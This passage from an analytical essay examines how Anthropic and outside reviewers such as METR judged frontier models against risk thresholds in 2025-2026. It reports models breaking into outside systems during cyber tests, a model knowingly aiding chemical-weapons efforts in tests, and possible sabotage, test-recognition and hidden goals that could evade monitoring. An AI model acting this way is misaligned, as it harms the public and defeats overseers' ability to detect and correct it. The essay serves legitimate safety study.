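Peter Barnett, who had objected to rule-outs in general since 2024, wrote that relying on the survey was "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy, which would probably have required a temporary halt to development. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the procedure "objectively nuts", but had some sympathy for Anthropic because nobody was pressing it or its competitors to do better. Mowshowitz, who quoted both, thought that Anthropic had made the right decision by a process that was breaking down.

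Barnett's complaint about the shift away from fixed tests is fair, but the rules in force in February 2026 would not have required a halt. A model over this threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Anthropic had decided to write such a case anyway, as a sabotage risk report, to avoid depending on a difficult judgment about the threshold. A mistake about the threshold would therefore have had limited practical consequences. It would matter much more at the next threshold, dramatic acceleration of AI progress, where the policy called for protecting the model's weights against states.

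In August 2026, Anthropic published a second risk report. According to the commentary *Reading It For The Cybers*, published as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had particular reason to distrust the survey because it had already tested how well programmers can judge AI's effect on their work. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers believed AI was speeding them up, but they took about 20 per cent longer with it.

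METR (2025) was much more confident that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows developers down, which it suspected might be untrue. The results for newer tools support that caution. METR (2026) started a larger experiment in August 2025 but judged the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Both kinds of selection probably made AI look less useful than it was.

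In the new experiment's raw estimates, AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Some readers misread this as proof of an 18 per cent boost to productivity, and Bowley (2026) set out to correct them in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across all tasks, but 12 per cent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not say by how much. If the same is true of Anthropic's staff, their descriptions of what a model does badly deserve more trust than their estimates of a productivity gain, which ranged from 30 to 700 per cent for Opus 4.6.

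The answer also depends on whether productivity means speed or the value of the work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates put the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times as high.

The developers in the first trial overestimated AI, so the trial does not show that Anthropic's employees underestimated Opus 4.6. If the employees made the same mistake, their doubts about the model would be more reassuring. But the employees had the harder task of predicting what the model could do in three months with tools that nobody had yet built. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this for a model they had hardly used. The policy analyst Dean Ball wanted to know more about the scaffold behind the 427-fold speed-up, and Mowshowitz hoped that every respondent had known about it.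 An employee who had seen only the 190-fold result could easily have underestimated how much better tools would help.

### Getting better evidence from experts

Most of the faults in the questionnaire would be easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each respondent had used the model and with what access. It also recommended either adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. Anthropic could measure the effect of framing by asking a randomly chosen half of the staff what the model can do and the other half what it cannot. Since several respondents had a different threshold in mind, the question should also describe the job concretely, for example by listing projects that a new researcher would complete in the first few months.

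With numerical answers, the company could see whether a low average hides a few people who are seriously worried. If 14 employees put the chance at 1 per cent and two put it at 60 per cent, the average is about 8 per cent, but the two may work in an area where the model already does most of the tasks, and their reasons could be more informative than the average. The company could also see whether the staff's estimates were rising from one model to the next before anyone crossed 50 per cent.

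A larger sample helps less than it seems to when the respondents are alike. Anthropic's employees use the same tools, hear the same internal reports and have a stake in the company's success, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If *n* people make equally large errors and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 16 respondents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent people, and 100 respondents to about 2.0. If the correlation were 0.2, 16 respondents would be equivalent to four.

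Anthropic could reduce the correlation by surveying outside researchers with the same access to the model as well as staff, and by collecting everyone's answers before they discuss them. Staff would still be needed because outsiders would know less about the job. Any follow-up should cover all respondents or a random sample, and the interviewer should not know what they answered.

None of this would show whether the respondents predict such events accurately. Testing that requires comparing their answers with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 40 per cent scores 0.16 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001. An answer of "below 50 per cent" cannot be scored this way because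 it covers both forecasts.

The question about Opus 4.6 had a deadline of three months, but it may never be clearly answered, because a company has little reason to keep building tools for a model after releasing a better one. Employees could instead predict whether a model will finish a specific week-long project without help by a given date. They could also forecast the measures that METR suggested as earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research. Someone who predicts these well might still be wrong about whether a model can do the whole job, which nobody has yet seen happen. But Anthropic would know whose forecasts had been accurate, and could give those people's opinions more weight when the tests no longer help.

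## From thresholds to written risk arguments

Anthropic could apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because the safeguards were ready and affordable. It could not do the same with ASL-4, because it had never specified what that level would consist of. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it knew that later frontier models would be close to the entry-level researcher threshold and "therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports" for each one, as it later explained in a passage that SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes.

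The policy at the time already required a written case of this kind for models over the threshold. By writing one for every strong model, the company would comply whether or not a model was over the threshold. Sabotage here means a model using its position inside an organisation to cause harm, for example by interfering with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

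Anthropic had already practised. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models that the company had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The first report under the promise, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed in February 2026 and ran to 53 pages. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* makes three main claims:

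- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains its models, give little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals.
- Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals.
- The model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

The last claim is an inability argument, so Anthropic still had to judge what its model could do, but now the question was whether it could deceive its testers. This argument gets weaker as models become more reliable.

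A written argument can also accommodate a bad result that would fail a fixed threshold. SOFX reported that Opus 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards making chemical weapons in some of Anthropic's tests, yet the company still rated the overall risk as very low. The rating is defensible because helping a malicious user is different from pursuing a hidden goal, but a reader cannot easily tell how bad a finding would have to be to change it. Outside reviewers can at least press for corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the original report and a revised version it received in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

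### The policy of February 2026

Thirteen days after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced its policy, explaining that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave biology as its example of a "zone of ambiguity", in which quick tests could not show whether the risk was low or high.

Precaution had settled what Anthropic itself should do when it could not rule out a dangerous capability. But Anthropic had also planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards. By 2026 it conceded that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company that already has inexpensive safeguards in place can reasonably act on a small chance of danger. A competitor that has yet to build them, or a legislature that would impose them on everyone,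 will want stronger evidence than a statement that Anthropic could not rule something out.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation that grades the security of model weights, described its highest grade, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

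It instead separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
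| Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by models with extensive access to sensitive assets | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
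| Automated or dramatically faster research in key fields, including AI | Security research, thorough records of AI development, systematic tests of models' behaviour and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The recommendations call for arguments because Anthropic had found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. In its view, independent bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate, probably through regulation.

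Until then, Anthropic relies mainly on risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They cover all the company's public models, and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. For each threat, a report must set out what the models can do, who or what might cause harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. Internal reviewers criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

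The revision also removed the burden of proof that had led to ASL-3. Anthropic now need only discuss in a risk report whether it believes that a model has crossed a threshold. An inconclusive test, which used to oblige the company to act, is now one consideration in its written argument.

### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version commits it to delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay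 until its own measures match theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, where commercial pressure to continue would be strongest. Anthropic argued that pausing alone in such a race could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

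Critics thought the revision gave up Anthropic's most important promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed it among the company's failings, saying that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised Amodei's defence of the revision as a need for flexibility. Amodei wrote that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier, and that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Those decisions included strong biological safeguards, which he said Anthropic had adopted after "concerning results" in uplift trials and after blocking possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

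Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. No rule forced Anthropic to do this. A company that slows down at its own discretion can also decide not to, so outsiders cannot rely on a slowdown as they could if the company had promised one.

Anthropic's argument about races also has no natural limit, because every developer can point to a less careful competitor. As a partial check, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison in deciding to go ahead. These requirements make the reasoning more visible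 and involve people other than the chief executive, but they give no one outside Anthropic's governance the power to refuse approval.

### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's current weapons levels, CB-1 and CB-2, correspond to the first two rows of the table. Unlike the old CBRN thresholds, they do not cover nuclear and radiological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. This is a firmer judgment than it made about Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

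The company placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", but by then it had changed the definition of that level. In February, the threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In the September system card, it covers models that could functionally replace rare experts. The new definition is more concrete to test, since testers can compare a model with actual specialists. On its face, it is also harder to meet, because a model that doubled the speed of a team that already had such a specialist would help significantly without replacing anyone.

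Anthropic has made close calls easier to handle partly by committing itself to less when a model crosses a threshold. A mistake about CB-2 would now have smaller consequences for the company than a mistake about CBRN-4 would have had in 2025. Crossing CBRN-4 would have required ASL-4, whereas crossing CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, commits Anthropic to extending existing kinds of protection to more uses and to advising governments. Anthropic includes the demanding security standard only in its recommendations for the industry.

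Anthropic also now varies its safeguards by user. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the version for beneficial work in those fields. The company can therefore keep precautionary safeguards for the general public while hindering vetted scientists less.

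### Comparing each model with the last

A developer that releases a model every few weeks cannot write a full risk argument each time. Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion only when a public model is significantly more capable than every model in the latest risk report. For other models, the company can reuse its earlier conclusion, on the grounds that a model no more capable than its predecessor adds no risk.

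This reasoning is often sound for misuse. If attackers can already use the older model, an equally capable new one gives them little they lack, provided its safeguards are at least as strong. The reasoning is less reliable for sabotage, because two equally capable models can have different goals after different training. Risk can also grow without any change in the model if the company gives it more access or checks its work less. The policy partly allows for this by requiring the discussion to cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but greater capability is still the trigger for that discussion.

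Anthropic also uses comparison for stronger models. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview argued that the risk was acceptable partly on the basis of experience with prior models. The company supported its low rating for automated research by Mythos 5.1 partly by noting that the model's ability to speed up the company's work was in line with current trends. For Mythos 5.2, it presented its analysis of alignment risk as a set of changes to an earlier analysis, or "as a delta", in Mowshowitz's phrase.

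The weakness is the frog-boiling effect that Anthropic had described in 2025, in which small steps add up unnoticed. Suppose that danger begins at 100 on some scale of ability, that a company has shown a model at 50 to be safe, and that it treats any gain of up to 10 per cent as insignificant. If each new model is 10 per cent better than the last, accurate comparisons would lead the company to judge the eighth safe even though it scores 107.

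Comparing each model with a fixed reference would prevent this, since the second new model in the example is already 21 per cent better than the original model at 50. Anthropic's old policy did this by measuring progress from the last model to receive a full assessment. The new policy measures from the latest risk report, so the reference moves at least every six months. That is adequate if each report makes a fresh case for its conclusion, but if a report also relies on the good record of earlier models, the drift can continue from one report to the next.

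Uncertainty accumulates in a similar way. If a company is 95 per cent sure that one model is below a threshold, and each of the next ten has a 3 per cent chance of being the one that crosses it, the chance that the last is over the line is about 30 per cent. A company that still used its original figure of 5 per cent would greatly underestimate the risk. Abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow, a danger Anthropic listed among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report, and a record of gradual change would give no warning of this.

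Outside testers have also had to rely on comparison. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, but METR could not establish an upper bound on its abilities without developing more hard tasks. METR instead relied on the trend and found the results consistent with a normal advance over earlier models. A small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

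When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, METR's tests could still have measured a much stronger model, and it used the trend mainly for forecasting. The Mythos 5 assessment had to rely on the trend because the tests were no longer hard enough.

### The misalignment argument and METR's review

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. The company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had recently broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Calvin's list, it first told Congress in a letter that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then walked the letter back. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after it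 disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A written risk argument can therefore fail because a safeguard was not working as described, even if the judgment about capability was right.

The misalignment section argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if hidden misalignment existed. A central claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with prior models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. According to the report, each line shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

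Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share a flaw. Suppose the record of earlier models leaves a 20 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and three other lines of evidence each halve the odds. If they are independent, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. If a model could hide its goals from all three kinds of check, the chance would stay near 20 per cent. Anthropic warned that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine more than one line of evidence at once.

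The report was candid about mistakes. Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures make the report a more credible account of the company's practices, but they weaken its case that those practices are reliable.

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company later gave evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but redacted nothing, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during the company's review.

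Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

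The doubt about detection is the most damaging, because a written argument can lose its value in the same way as a saturated test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is high, and that the company correctly reports "low" in 95 per cent of cases where the risk is low. If its methods would also catch 90 per cent of high-risk cases, a report of "low" reduces the chance of high risk to about 1.2 per cent. If they would catch only 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 7.6 per cent, so the report provides little information.

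METR's reason for agreeing will also stop holding. Anthropic had started writing risk arguments so that it would depend less on close judgments about capability, but its reviewers were still reassured mostly by what the models could not do. Cotra described the wider problem as a lack of standards. Companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

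### Closer access and a threshold possibly crossed

Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". If so, a model that looked like a normal step forward had crossed the threshold, and neither the tests nor the trend had shown it.

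The better access came with a new difficulty for readers, who have to trust METR's judgment on the question where the evidence was hardest to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss and warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations.

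Anthropic has since warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the higher threshold, its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the warning from the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Under the February version of the policy, a model at that level would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay could also apply, depending on how far ahead it was and how careful its competitors were, but the company expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

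## What a theory of evaluation would have to supply

Saturated tests, small trials, staff surveys and long written arguments all left developers and their reviewers unsure how close a model was to a threshold. Many researchers attribute this to the immaturity of the field. They say testers lack a theory of evaluation, meaning a tested account of what a result implies about real harm and how far wrong it could be. Other explanations are secret threat information, rushed testing, commercial incentives and the speed at which models change, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

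### The case for a science of evaluations

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for developers, published *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* in 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The piece described model testing as more an art than a science. Small changes in prompt format had moved some open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points, and Anthropic had seen shifts of about five points from changes as small as an extra space before the answer.

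Rankings also depended on the prompting technique. Google had reported a record for its Gemini Ultra model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using a new technique. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher when both models used a more standard one, and days later Microsoft narrowly beat Google's record with another technique. If a new prompt can beat a record within days, a tester has little reason to treat a low score as a model's limit.

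Apollo Research hoped that evaluation would mature as aviation had, from early attempts at flight to safety standards based on statistics and enforced by law. Testers in a mature field could state what a test measures, how much of a model's possible input it covers, and whether the result would hold under other conditions. They could guarantee, for example, that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance under normal use. Specialists in evaluation supported Apollo's call in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), but warned against redoing work that already exists.

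In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed in a personal capacity. The resulting paper, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), concluded that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Taken literally, that undercuts every rule-out the companies had published. But the paper's example, a model that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, does not fully support this conclusion, because it shows that testers missed a gap in the safeguards, not that they underestimated the model's abilities.

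The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour after release, and no set of tests can anticipate every failure. In one study, models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than their counterparts, yet scored about the same on benchmarks. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that the science of evaluation "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers".

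These statements establish that the field is immature. To explain why, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of ability only under some theory of what ability is, and that testers seldom state theirs. Most testers score models by the share of questions they answer correctly, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates a hidden ability from the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore receive different ability estimates.

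A third family of theories treats ability as a set of separate skills. In one version, success requires every relevant skill, as rule-out tests assume. In another, any one of them is enough. These theories also include a "slip" rate, at which someone with the skills fails anyway, and a "guess" rate, at which someone without them succeeds. Poor elicitation raises the slip rate, and leaked answers raise the guess rate.

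Jo and Wilson show that different theories of ability lead to systematically different readings of the same benchmark results. They do not claim that any one theory is right, and they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers would declare and defend their assumptions. Testers can therefore choose among several theories, but they have no evidence about which one fits a weapons threshold.

### From a score to a harm

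The most important missing part is a validated link between test scores and harm. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) observes that testing improved safety in other industries because it tracked real-world risks. For instance, reports of medical devices failing for patients of some races led American regulators to issue new guidelines on who should take part in trials. Cyber testers can likewise learn from real intrusions, but biosecurity testers cannot wait for an attack to learn from.

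Evaluators can build tests around a whole path to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular actor can cause a particular harm. Money, expertise, materials and laboratories are rungs the actor may already have, and a model may add others. Evaluators would specify the actor and the outcome, identify the obstacle that the model weakens, and list the steps that remain. This approach explains why the same model can help a trained biologist a great deal and a novice little, but it does not show how to measure how much an actor needs in total to reach the gate.

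The Frontier Model Forum describes a version that testers can run, called a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with or without a model. The laboratory trial with 153 novices came closest to this in biology, although participants did not have to connect the steps.

The laboratory trial also shows that the link between written tests and practical success is still weak. CSIS cites a UK government study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10 per cent could do it with only the internet, about 34 per cent could do it with the model. The laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work. The tasks differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but nobody can convert one into the other. To do that, researchers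 would need many people to write a protocol and then attempt it. Only nine of the trial's 153 novices completed the core tasks, far too few to show which written scores predict success.

Even before attempting this, testers could check whether a test measures what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from psychology to 56 benchmarks: scores on tests of the same ability should correlate, and scores on tests of different abilities should not correlate too closely. Earlier researchers had found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general capability. If rankings on a weapons test do too, a high score may show only that the model is strong overall.

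### A bound on missed ability

Apollo Research suggested measuring how much "optimization power" it takes to bring out a behaviour, such as the computing power that the best available methods need to produce it once. A tester could then claim that an attacker would need at least a certain amount of effort, which is easier to defend than claiming that a model cannot do something. But effort comes in different kinds, and a tester who measured only computing power would have missed the large gains that Google's Project Naptime got from GPT-4 Turbo by giving it better tools.

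Pretraining loss, a newer candidate, avoids most of the elicitation problem because measuring it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or on the model's cooperation. It reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before it learns to act as an assistant. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

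Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, including how to write code and solve science problems. It also does not show which abilities would help an attacker. Companies could therefore know a model's exact loss without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

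### Margins in the decision lines

A developer could account for statistical error by requiring the score plus a margin to stay below the threshold. For a test of *n* independent questions on which a model gets a share *p* right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit that the true score would exceed only about one time in twenty.

If the line is 50 per cent, a model would have to score 41 per cent or less on 100 questions, or 45 per cent or less on 400, to count as below it. If formatting alone can shift scores by five points, the developer should lower the line by another five, which reduces the highest passing scores to 37 and 40 per cent. Extra questions reduce random error but not errors that affect every question, such as those caused by a poor prompt. Anthropic published no such rule for its trial of Claude Opus 4, where the range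 of uncertainty included the line.

Deciding how much risk the margin should leave is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adapts a method from aviation and nuclear power. A company first states the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then works out which test score would correspond to that much risk, subtracts a safety margin, and sets a measurable standard for the safeguards that must follow. All twelve companies in the assessment scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, mostly because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Song and colleagues wanted better measurement partly so that such margins could shrink.

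### Combining evidence that conflicts

For Opus 4, Anthropic had one virology score above its rule-in threshold and a trial result below its limit for acceptable risk, and it did not state a method for weighing them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter form of safety case. Its "Understanding Basis" must show that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why not. It must also show that the argument's simplifications, such as treating a written plan as a stand-in for laboratory work, are true enough for the decision.

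The person who makes the decision would also sign a statement that they understand the safety case well enough. They would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and they would have to list anything they do not understand. This addresses the danger that a company in a hurry could use AI to write a persuasive safety case that none of its leaders understands.

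Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found it workable, and it led them to change the safety case. But they have not yet tried their tests of understanding on any decision-maker. The method also supplies no weights, so two people could both understand the evidence on Opus 4 and still disagree. Song and colleagues list techniques for combining expert judgments, such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. Other industries use these techniques, but AI developers had not widely adopted them by 2025.

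### How long a test will last

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their equation predicts a model's score from its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A steep slope means the questions are similarly hard, so scores rise quickly once models begin to solve them. Because benchmarks overlap, the scale can continue after any one of them saturates. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

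The same equation gives a rough forecast of a test's useful life. Scores rise from 20 to 80 per cent over 2.77/*α* units of capability, where *α* is the test's slope. For a hypothetical test with a slope of 5, that is about 0.55 units, or one year at the average pace and 10 to 15 months across the interval. A developer could start building a replacement when the test is introduced instead of when models pass it.

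Such forecasts would probably be too optimistic for the newest tests. Few models do well on these tests at first, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate their difficulty. The pace of progress may also change. A forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress because reasoning models arrived. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases with no acceleration.

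Developers have taken this candidate furthest. It continues as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and Anthropic began using a version of the index with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

However, the scale cannot locate a biological threshold. Ho and colleagues put Opus 4 at 2.26 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 2.22, a gap equal to about four weeks of progress, although Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's o3, which the company left below High, scored 2.51. A scale built only from biology tests might do better, but it would need scores from many models on the same tests, and companies keep many of their most relevant tests private.

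### Four rival diagnoses

Each explanation leads to different expectations, which the events of 2025 and 2026 can partly check.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing theory | Testers with good access and no stake in the result still cannot agree on what it means |
| Withheld threat information | Testers with security clearance can settle cases that others cannot, and fields without secrets give clear answers |
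| Too little time and access | Longer tests with fuller access give clear answers |
| Incentives and secrecy | Companies resolve close calls in favour of release, and outsiders find avoidable faults |
| No possible bound | Rule-outs expire faster than methods improve, and only positive findings last |

Secrecy about threats may explain some of the uncertainty in test results. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or military systems, and recommends that government agencies, national laboratories and outside experts write tests for specific kinds of attacker. Anthropic has limited knowledge of state weapons programmes and of the government's nuclear test results. Answers are clearer in cybersecurity, where much information about flaws is public and OpenAI could establish that Astra had reached Critical. But secrecy cannot explain the uncertainty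 over AI research, because Anthropic knows exactly what its junior researchers do and still could not tell from its tests whether a model could replace one.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage cap, so they reach the cap before they can finish large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blamed the voluntary nature of access, saying "you have to stay on their good side". Testers are also short of money. A customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder cyber test based on unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each on a market where governments such as Russia's and North Korea's also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

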